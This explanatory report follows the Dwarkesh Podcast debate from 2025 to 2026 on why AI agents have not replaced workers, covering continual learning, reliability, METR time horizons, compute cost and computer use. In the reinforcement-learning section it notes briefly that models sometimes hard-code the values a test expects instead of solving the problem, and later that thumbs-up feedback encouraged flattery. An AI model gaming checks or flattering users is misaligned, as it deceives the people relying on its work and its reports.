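# What keeps AI agents from replacing workers: the debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast

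## The question and the people who debated it

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have long done better on tests than at work. By the spring of 2025 they could solve competition problems in mathematics and programming that most people can't, yet very few employers had given one a whole job to do. Since April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, his guests and his readers have debated why.

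The debate is about *labor substitution*, in which an employer uses an AI system to do a worker's whole job, not just some of its tasks. The systems are *agents*, AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Most participants had office work in mind, and several measured progress against a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI system that can take over any job done at a computer without anyone redesigning the job around it.

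### The participants and their interests

Patel interviews historians, geneticists and physicists as well as AI researchers. Fortune (2025) put his following at over 1 million, and the British interview show Triggernometry repeated his nickname, "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster", in its profile *Dwarkesh Patel* (2026). In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he reminded readers that he is not an AI researcher. But he pays people to edit his show, and by his own estimate he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do parts of the post-production.

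The debate opened on 17 April 2025, when Patel published a long conversation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They had been running Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and had just left to found a company called Mechanize. *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* followed on 22 May, with two researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sholto Douglas worked on training models by reinforcement learning (RL), and Trenton Bricken studied what happens inside them. LLMs are large language models, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can.

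Patel answered them eleven days later, on 2 June 2025, in an essay titled "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". He quoted Bricken and disagreed with him, and readers wrote long replies. One of those readers, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast as a guest in August 2026.

Patel published his interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, on 17 October 2025 as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel restated and sharpened his own position on 2 December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed much of it in an interview with Patel on 13 February 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

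Four more essays followed that summer. On 8 June, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) compared how much data people and models need to learn a skill. Later that month, he discussed how models might learn from the work they do in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. At the end of July, he turned to another obstacle, the price of computing power, in a piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he gave himself two hours to write. The Dwarkesh Podcast published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* on 7 August.

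Nearly everyone on this list had money or a career that depended on the answer. Mechanize aims to automate all work, and Patel invested his own money in it at an early stage, which he disclosed at the top of the episode page. Douglas and Bricken worked for Anthropic, which sells AI models, and Amodei runs it. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's yearly revenue had grown from about $1 billion in 2024 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and such growth depends on customers believing that agents can do real work. The show's sponsors also have a stake in the answer. Scale, which supplies AI companies with training data, sponsored both of the spring 2025 episodes. Labelbox, which sells practice tasks for reinforcement learning, sponsored the Karpathy and Amodei interviews, and Google advertised its models on two episodes.

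Most of these interests favor the view that AI will soon do a great deal of work, so the doubters were often arguing against their own interests. Erdil and Besiroglu had founded a company to automate every job and still thought it would take decades. Patel, who invested in their company, has spent much of his time since June 2025 explaining what the models cannot do, and in December he ridiculed the kind of training that one of his sponsors supplies. They may still be wrong, but salesmanship is a poor explanation of their doubts. It is harder to separate knowledge from interest with the Anthropic guests, because their jobs give them a reason for optimism and also let them watch new models in training before outsiders can.

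### How the models learn and run

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the main phase of training, the developer feeds the model text and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next, from a vocabulary that Bricken put at roughly 50,000. The training program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this many trillions of times. Bricken pointed out to Patel that this gives a very dense signal, since every token provides information about how to adjust the weights.

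*Inference* is running the trained model to produce output. The weights normally stay fixed after training, no matter how many people use the model or what they tell it. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over billions of later sessions, but pays for inference on every token the model reads or writes. An agent that works for hours, reading files and trying things out, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. Training and inference use the same sort of chips, and in June 2026 Patel estimated that 30 to 50 percent of an AI company's computing power goes to inference.

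The *context window* is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once while it runs, including the user's instructions, any documents supplied, and everything the model has written so far. Karpathy told Patel that what a model absorbed in training is a "hazy recollection", like a person's memory of a book read a year ago, while the contents of the context window are more like working memory. A model asked about a book will often get the gist, but its answers are much better if the user pastes in the chapter. The window empties when the session ends, unless someone saves its contents, and nothing in it changes the weights. An agent that spent Monday learning its way around a company's files therefore starts Tuesday with only the notes it wrote down, if any.

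The last piece is *reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards*, which Douglas named as the big change of the year before his interview. The model attempts a task, often hundreds or thousands of times, rather than imitating text. A program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An earlier method relied on people choosing the better of two answers, but people are poor judges (they tend to prefer the longer one, for example). A program can instead check a mathematics answer against the correct one, or run tests on code.

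This largely explains which abilities arrived early. Asked why the models had improved so much faster at software engineering than at anything else, Douglas told Patel that software is very verifiable, while nobody has an equivalent test for a great essay. Even software tests are imperfect, because models sometimes find out what a test looks for and write in the expected values without solving the problem. The method also needs the model to succeed now and then, because a model that fails every attempt gets no reward to learn from. A long task may yield only one piece of feedback, at the end, which is very little compared with the correction at every token in the earlier phase. Much office work consists of long tasks with no automatic check.

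### Tasks and jobs

In April 2025 Erdil remarked that agents at the time couldn't even book a flight properly. When Patel asked how much it would change his mind if they learned to, Erdil suggested it wouldn't change much. "Nobody gets a job where they're paid to book flights," he said. Patel replied that some people do. Erdil answered that travel agents spend only a small fraction of their working time booking hotels and flights, though people imagine that is all they do. A machine that did the booking perfectly would therefore leave most of the job undone.

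Patel then argued that the rest of what people do at a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil granted that the individual tasks may be simple, but said that everything a person does in the world also consists of simple movements of the arms, head and tongue. He said the difficulty lies in putting the pieces together, because the tasks in a job are connected.

Neither man gave figures on how travel agents spend their day, and Erdil's example is weaker than he made it sound. Fourteen months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a recording of his essay on data, Patel listed travel agents among the workers whose jobs were predictable enough for machines to take over long before modern AI. Both claims can be true. Once travelers book for themselves online, the trade needs fewer agents, even though no program does everything an agent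 used to do. Automating a task can reduce the number of jobs without a machine taking over any whole job. So neither a fall in employment nor a machine that performs a job's best-known task is enough to show labor substitution.

Patel's own business is a smaller example. By June 2025, Claude could rewrite his automatically generated transcripts, though not very well, and he still hired a person to do it.

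The distinction has caused the most confusion in software engineering. Amodei complained to Patel that when he predicted AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code, people took him to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. He called the two "worlds apart" and set out the steps between them. A model might write 90 percent of the code, then all of it. Next it might carry out 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features, setting up computers and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Even then engineers could move on to managing the models, and a 90 percent fall in demand for engineers is a later step. Patel had made a similar point about compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions a machine can run. In one sense they already write all software, but nobody treats that as a measure of how many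 programmers they replaced.

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" needs the same care, because two people who agree completely about the technology could give very different dates for its arrival if they read the phrase differently. When Patel asked his April 2025 guests when to expect one, Besiroglu asked whether it had to do everything that people can do remotely or only most things. Erdil said he meant "literally everything".

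### Three explanations and a test

The participants offered three main explanations for the lack of labor substitution.

- Agents do not learn on the job, so they never build up the knowledge of a particular workplace that makes an employee useful.
- Agents make too many mistakes, or lack skills that long and messy work requires, such as operating ordinary software through the screen.
- The computing power to run capable agents is too scarce and too expensive for them to take over much of the work that people do.

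Most speakers held more than one of these views. Karpathy's reasons why nobody uses an agent as an employee, for example, included that agents lack intelligence and can't remember what they are told.

Two hypothetical questions help distinguish them. Would firms replace workers with today's agents if inference were free? If agents could do the whole job, would there be enough chips to run them for less than workers' wages?

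A little arithmetic shows what the questions separate. Say that a year of some job costs an employer a wage *W*. An agent doing the same work uses *h* hours of chip time at a price of *p* per hour. The employer also pays *s* for people to check the agent's output, repair its mistakes and do the parts of the job it can't. Replacing the worker saves money only if

*p* × *h* + *s* < *W*.

If inference were free, *p* would be zero and the condition for replacing the worker would reduce to *s* < *W*. If the employer would still have to pay someone close to a full wage to supervise the agent and finish its work, no fall in chip prices will lead the employer to replace the worker, and the obstacle is capability. Weak learning and poor reliability both make *s* large. If the employer would replace the worker if inference were free, but doesn't at today's prices, the obstacle is cost.

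The second question is whether *p* × *h* would stay below *W* if an agent were so good that *s* almost vanished. Using today's price would be a mistake, because employers who could replace an engineer with a chip would bid against each other for chips. In his July 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that the rent of such a chip could rise toward the engineer's pay. The number of workers replaced would then depend on the number of chips. So the answer to both questions may be no, with limited capability holding agents back today and a shortage of chips holding them back once they improve.

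Amodei offered a rival explanation, which the arithmetic leaves out. He argued that firms take time to adopt even a tool that works, because lawyers have to approve it, someone has to change the security permissions, and old software needs rewriting. Patel has called this explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. The first question has to allow firms enough time to set the agents up, so that slow adoption is not mistaken for a lack of ability.

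Cost and capability are also not fully separate, since extra computing power can add some capability. Amodei told Patel that "the only thing blocking long context is inference", so free inference would presumably allow larger context windows and agents that keep more of their work in view. It would also allow many more attempts at each task. Patel mentioned a paper from Tsinghua University in which models without the extra reinforcement learning did as well as models with it, provided they got enough tries at each question. Douglas doubted that the result would hold for models with much more of that training. More tries help only when someone can tell which one succeeded. For code, tests do that with little effort. In a job without such a check, a person has to review the attempts, and that person's time adds to *s*.

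## Learning on the job

Patel's own explanation for the lack of labor substitution is that models don't get better at a job by doing it. Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, as when an employee gets better at a job. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel built the argument on three premises:

- Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Their raw intelligence matters less.
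- A model loses what it has learned about a user or a workplace when the session ends.
- Prompts, written summaries and custom reinforcement learning don't make up for that loss.

He concluded that big companies are not reorganizing around AI because it is "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", rather than because their management is stodgy.

Most of Patel's evidence came from the hundred or so hours he had spent building tools for his show. He had models rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays one passage at a time. These are short, text-in, text-out tasks, which ought to suit a language model, yet he rated the results "5/10". The essay-writing sessions are the most informative. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so Patel rewrote a paragraph himself, showed it to the model and rudely told it what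 had been wrong. Its suggestions for the next paragraph could then be good. Only the text in the context window had changed, not the weights, so the model evidently had the skill but had lacked information about what Patel wanted, and it lacked that information again at the start of the next session.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student starts to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced, and fails, so the teacher improves the notes. Patel argued that no notes will ever be good enough, because a player has to practice.

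Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, relies on notes of this kind. When a session gets long, it replaces the record with a summary. Patel wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agent would often undo an optimization the two of them had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Developers can also train a model further on a particular kind of work, but then someone has to build practice tasks for each skill, which nobody had to do for Patel's editors to become very good.

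### If progress stopped

Bricken told Patel in May 2025 that if AI research got no further, developers would still automate white-collar tasks with existing methods within five years, even if they had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Patel answered in his essay that if progress stopped that day, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear.

The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, and Patel agreed that AI would take over many tasks. They also imagined progress stalling in different ways. Douglas, whose point Bricken was repeating, supposed that the algorithms stopped improving while companies kept collecting data and training on it. Patel considered that case as well, and thought more data would leave white-collar work in much the same position unless models could learn on the job. Neither side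 showed a calculation for its number.

Douglas's reason was economic. Next to what employers pay in salaries for office work, he told Patel, the cost of collecting the data is so small that the effort is "trivially worthwhile". Suppose that gathering the data for some skill and training a model on it costs *C*, and that the model then saves each of *k* workplaces an amount *v*. The effort pays if

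*C* < *k* × *v*.

For a task like processing invoices, *k* is enormous and Douglas is plainly right.

Patel gave his best counterexample in a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. At a dinner, a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist would have some other small task the next day. Here *k* is 1, and nobody will build a training pipeline for the task. Patel argued that every job contains a great many such tasks.

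The disagreement is therefore about how much of a job consists of work that many other people also do. In June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel conceded that developers can train models on the common tasks of accountants, analysts and software engineers. The training is wasteful, but the cost is spread over billions of sessions. He said that how much work falls outside these common tasks is more a question about jobs than about AI research. He still offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. The research group Forethought considered a stronger version of the worry, that developers will need millions of recorded examples of every job and years or decades to collect them. It doubted that this would stop AI progress from accelerating.

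The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, raised a different objection to the 25 percent estimate. He thought firms would develop new ways of working to suit what the models can do, rather than give up because the models don't fit "human-shaped holes". If he is right, a firm could cut jobs without ever having a drop-in remote worker. Patel's premises have little bearing on that possibility, because they concern a model that takes over a job in its current form.

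### Whether notes are enough

Douglas was less ready than Patel to give up on written memory. He described a method already in use, in which the model writes down what a user wanted and the software puts those notes into later prompts. He said it was an open question whether this would be "totally sufficient" or whether developers would also have to update the weights for each user. So far, he said, developers had explored only the notes. He would prefer real learning on the job and expected it to start over the next year or two.

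He also explained why it is hard to turn a user's reactions into training. OpenAI had found that a thumbs-up can be a terrible reward signal because it encouraged flattery. Douglas often closes a suggestion from Claude that is 90 percent right and copies the part he wants, and a system that counted this as a failure would learn the wrong lesson.

Mowshowitz was blunter, and called part of Patel's trouble a "Skill Issue". If a few paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Patel can save some examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code forgets why an optimization is there, someone can explain it in a code comment, as human programmers do, though Mowshowitz didn't know whether this worked yet. He also pointed out that many employees earn nothing for their firm for years, and that an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and four of residency, while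 hardly anyone had put comparable effort into an AI system for one job. He suspected that Patel's work is unusually hard to automate, since most office work is far less personal.

Saved examples work well for the essay-writing problem but less well for the case Patel cares about most, a video editor who after six months has a feel for what Patel and his audience like, because much of that knowledge isn't written down. Someone also has to choose the examples and keep them up to date, which adds to *s*, the cost of supervising an agent and finishing its work.

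### A difference of degree

Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay, including his doubt that white-collar work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress. But he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning is different in kind from human learning. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, he guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Models could learn the same way, but they are worse at checking their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing the check. They also have lower *sample efficiency*, meaning they improve less from each example or piece of feedback. Greenblatt thought both were improving.

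He added that something else was holding the models back on most useful tasks. At the time, agents working alone on software couldn't match people who had three hours, and he blamed poor agency and general confusion. This counts against Patel's first premise, because three hours is too short to learn much about a workplace. Unless those people already knew the code, their advantage came from something other than knowledge of the workplace.

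If the gap is one of degree, its size matters. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode on data, Patel estimated that a person sees or hears about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He called that nearly a millionfold difference, though the low end of his range gives a fifty-thousandfold difference.

Bricken had suggested to Patel that size might explain much of it. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and the models of 2025 were probably still much smaller than the brain, with its 30 to 300 trillion synapses. Patel's reply used a *scaling law*, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs:

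*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would eliminate the *N* term but not the *D* term. When a developer balances size and data to make the best use of a given amount of computing power, the two terms are roughly equal, so removing one lets the other almost double without raising the error. With the published constants (*b* is about 0.28), the model could then reach the same error with about a ninth of the data. Patel rounded this to a factor of ten, which is tiny compared with the gap he was trying to close. The calculation covers the main phase of training, not what a model learns within its context window, where a few examples are often enough.

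These views lead to different dates. Patel offered an even bet on 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job on the job as easily and quickly as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of this by the end of 2028. He called this his only serious disagreement with Patel in the comment that Mowshowitz reprinted under Kokotajlo's name. He expected AI to outdo the best human programmers by about early 2028 and then speed up AI research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. Mowshowitz was also inclined to bet against Patel's date.

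In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared this plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and makes it up in volume. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. But a system might not need that ability, since much of the research is writing code and running experiments, where feedback comes quickly. Greenblatt expected AI to automate its own research before it matched the best human learners.

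### Slow adoption or missing ability

In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel explained why he called slow adoption "cope". He borrowed one argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes: skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and an AI that could do what they do would too. Patel thought the AI would fit in even more easily, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of risking an unknown hire. Yet knowledge workers earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, which he put at roughly 10,000 times the AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue of $9 billion to $10 billion means the gap is a factor of a few thousand at most, which is still huge.

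In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei answered Patel with the example of Claude Code. It is very easy to set up, and developers at large companies have no obvious reason to start using it later than those at startups, but they start many months later. Large companies have to clear legal and security hurdles, and their executives have to explain to managers how 3,000 developers will get it. Since the product is the same for both, differences in the model's ability can't easily account for the delay. But a delay of months in adopting a tool is a small part of what Patel wanted to explain. Amodei also said he did not think the models were "basically at AGI", and Patel accepted that adoption might cause a slight slowdown.

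Surveys from late 2026 give a rough test. In a two-year study by the polling company Gallup and two partner organizations, 28 percent of US employees said they use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

Low use fits either explanation, because an employee who doesn't use AI may work for a company that hasn't approved it, or may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

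People who already use AI often are a better test, since adoption no longer holds them back. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that employees who use AI reported gains in speed and creativity. AI has changed their work mostly by taking over parts of it, which supports Patel's view. This evidence is weak, because a survey of employees leaves out anyone who has already lost a job to AI, and low adoption among colleagues may limit what a frequent user can change.

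### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Amodei also doubted that continual learning was necessary. He told Patel that an agent's lack of experience at the company is not one of the main complaints about coding agents. Patel replied that programmers are a special case because the code itself is a written record of the project. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it meant that a model could learn from reading the code what a new employee takes six months to learn.

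They then applied the idea to Patel's video editors. Amodei imagined an AI that would watch earlier interviews, read the audience's reactions, study past edits and put questions to the staff. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years it would match an editor with six months' experience, if models could reliably operate a computer. He noted that a context window of a million tokens holds as much as a person could read in days or weeks. He thought this and broad training might be enough to get all or most of the way to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

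By then Patel rated models at about seven out of ten for finding clips, but he still hired people because he couldn't coach a model as he would an employee. Nobody had taught the models his preferences in the meantime, so the better score presumably came from newer releases. His essay had underrated this alternative to learning on the job, in which an employer waits for the next model. Mowshowitz was losing patience with the subject, and wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Patel "remains remarkably obsessed with continual learning".

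In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel considered the case for long context windows. He granted that if six months of work fitted into the window, a model might not need new weights. His main objection was that long contexts use too much memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its window, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. The same model retains less than a tenth of a bit per token of its training data. Patel argued that people also compress what they learn, and that this helps them see general patterns.

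Patel favored *on-policy self-distillation*, which uses two copies of a model. One has worked with a customer for a while and has the record of that work in its context window. The other attempts real tasks without the record. Training adjusts the second copy's weights so that its prediction for each token moves closer to the experienced copy's. Nobody needs to write an automatic check, and the second copy gets feedback at every token instead of a single reward at the end. However, changing weights normally takes a lot of data, and one session with one customer supplies very little. Patel also described a more speculative approach, in which the model builds a simulation of the workplace and practices there.

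### What learns across sessions, and the 2032 date

A few products learn after release. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, updates its model according to which suggestions people accept. Patel explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that this is possible because Cursor Tab makes the same kind of prediction more than 400 million times a day. It doesn't learn anything specific to one company. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the startup Engram describe training a separate model for each team by adding small sets of extra weights. Written notes are still the common method. In August 2026, Patel was still arguing on the Dwarkesh Podcast, again using his saxophone analogy, that an AI can't do a whole job as well as a person if it carries only text files between sessions.

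Others were still working on the problem that autumn. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* features Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript in which the founder of China's DeepSeek apparently gives continual learning the same importance, though the company has not confirmed it. By early December 2026, no major lab appeared to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from each customer's work.

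Patel has not publicly changed his 2032 date. In December 2025 he wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people might take another five to ten years, or until late 2030 to late 2035. In a June 2026 essay he was more hopeful about the near term, suggesting that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and pass on what it had learned to the base model. Douglas's warning about thumbs-up ratings applies here too. Even if this early version works, it is compatible with 2032, because Patel had always expected a "broken early version" long before one that learns like a person. He gave no date in his August predictions.

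Once a model has months of experience with a company, Patel wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast, switching to another will be like firing an employee and training a new one, and its maker will be able to charge more as a result. He expected companies to anticipate this and try to avoid it, and AI labs to offer subsidies or withhold their best models to win them over. Some employers may therefore turn down an AI, at least for a while, even if it can learn their work.

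## Reliability and missing skills

An agent that learned on the job would still make a poor employee if it kept making mistakes. *Reliability* is how often an agent gets something right. Engineers count it in "nines": 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Long tasks need a lot of nines. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and a task has *n* steps, it gets through the whole task without a mistake with probability

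*p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. If the success rate per step rises to 99.9 percent, the agent completes the task 90 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A 99 percent reliable agent that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes will do about as well as a 99.9 percent reliable agent that fixes none. This helps explain why agents are best at programming, where a failed test reveals the mistake. But mistakes can also share a cause. When Patel brought up Claude's attempt to play the video game Pokémon Red, Erdil said that Claude got stuck in the Mount Moon cave for 48 hours, even though it could probably have told a human player how to get through, because the internet is full of advice about the game. An agent that made only random mistakes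 would presumably have gotten out sooner.

### The dispute over nines

In 2024 Douglas told Patel that agents needed a few extra nines of reliability. When Patel reminded him of this in May 2025, Douglas said a lack of reliability was "probably not what's limiting them". He now blamed a lack of context and the scope of the tasks. He said agents could solve very hard problems that were clearly defined, but struggled with vague ones that required exploration or changes to many files. His rule of thumb was that agents' performance depends on whether they have a good feedback loop.

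Bricken disagreed. "I still think that it's the nines of reliability," he said. The first time he used an early version of Anthropic's computer-use agent, it planned a camping trip very well and even navigated a US government booking site. He thinks agents struggle with the random clutter of the web, such as cookie-consent pop-ups.

Unreliability and missing skills need different remedies. More attempts and more checking can make up for occasional mistakes, but they help little if the agent lacks the skill altogether.

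Karpathy spent about five years at Tesla working on self-driving cars, and in October 2025 he told Patel that progress there had been a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He thought the team got through perhaps two or three nines while he was there.

In the simple model above, each extra nine of reliability lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If each nine takes the same time to add, task length grows exponentially, and the time per nine determines how fast.

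### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes 50 percent of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. To find it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and measures how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

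In April 2025 Patel put the horizon's doubling time at seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best public models had reached horizons of as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. In the simple model, that adds one nine of reliability a year, about twice as fast as Karpathy's team managed with cars.

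An employer would want more than a 50 percent success rate, though, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and only 25 minutes at 80 percent, as a LessWrong user noted at the time (tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*). If the model had failed only through independent slips that added up over time, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It was evidently also failing some short tasks for other reasons, as one would expect from Douglas's diagnosis.

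Measurement has also become harder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the test had few very long tasks and that the models could already complete nearly all of its tasks.

Erdil raised a more basic objection with Patel, that METR's tasks had to be compact and self-contained with a clear score, unlike real research. The November 2026 update partly addressed this objection by adding open-ended tasks. METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

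Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length benchmark trends predict. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam made the predictions by converting a general index of model ability into METR's units, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, but it is still too large to ignore.

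### Counting the missing capabilities

Erdil and Besiroglu believed that agents lacked whole capabilities, and they tried to estimate how long the rest would take to arrive. Their argument to Patel has four steps:

1. In about ten years, developers increased the computing power that goes into the largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. Over that period AI gained roughly three major capabilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including code and perhaps mathematics. That is about one for every three years, or for every three orders of magnitude.
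3. Matching people at all remote work takes several more. Besiroglu suggested staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and video as fully as people do.
4. Developers can afford only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories take up a sizable share of world output.

Erdil expected AI to be able to do literally every remote job by about 2045. Besiroglu shortened that timeline by "five years or by 20%", which gives 2040 or 2041.

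The 2045 date doesn't follow directly from these numbers. If three capabilities took three years each, they would arrive by 2034. If each required three orders of magnitude more computing power, all three would require nine, but the three or four that remain are enough for only one capability. The date therefore depends on how fast AI improves once developers can no longer multiply their computing power, and neither man gave a figure for that.

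The count is also somewhat arbitrary. Chess, Go and the video game Dota make up one capability on their list, and so do coding and mathematics. Someone who counted them separately would get a faster rate, and perhaps a longer list of what is missing. Patel objected that some of the steps had taken little extra computing power. Turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1 percent more, and reasoning seemed to have needed little too, so he asked why agency should be different. Besiroglu answered that these steps look easy only in hindsight. In 2015, a reasoning model would have required tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of training data that nobody had assembled. He thought agency might look simple too after a few years of work. This is a good answer, but it also weakens the count. If most of the work behind a capability is groundwork, the next one may take little work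 because the groundwork is already there.

There are reasons to expect the rate to rise or fall from its past level. Besiroglu cited *Moravec's paradox*, that machines quickly master things people find hard, such as chess, and struggle with things people find easy. He explained that evolution had much longer to perfect the skills that seem easy. If those are the skills AI still lacks, they may take longer than the earlier ones did.

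On the other side, AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this. Even so, the estimate is some evidence against Erdil's argument that automating research would be harder than people expected and that progress depends heavily on computing power for experiments.

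The two men also compared language models to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero once looked like a first step toward general intelligence, but researchers had little success applying it to other fields, such as mathematics. Patel put this comparison to Douglas a month later. Douglas replied that AlphaZero's games were ideal for reinforcement learning because one side always wins, which always provides a reward to learn from. He said such a program would never earn a reward on real-world tasks, while a language model already knows enough to earn one some of the time. Douglas's reply is convincing for tasks where a program can recognize success, but it doesn't address other tasks.

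### Computer use and the tax forecast

*Computer use* is an agent's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave three reasons to expect slow progress. First, trials are long. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly, and processing images makes each trial more expensive. Second, there is little data, because the internet holds vast amounts of text but no comparable record of people using software. Patel quoted Mechanize's comparison with trying to train GPT-4 on all the text data available in 1980. Third, even simple ideas take a long time to engineer. He pointed out that two years had passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. (It was actually about 18 months.)

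Douglas had told Patel eleven days earlier that he saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering. Models can already see what is on a screen, and the tasks are only slightly harder to turn into a feedback loop. He thought computer use lagged because the labs had focused on coding, which was worth more money, and because researchers would rather work on problems that impress them than on spreadsheets.

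Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites and email people for missing invoices. He thought AI's ability to use computers was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, which came out four years before GPT-4.

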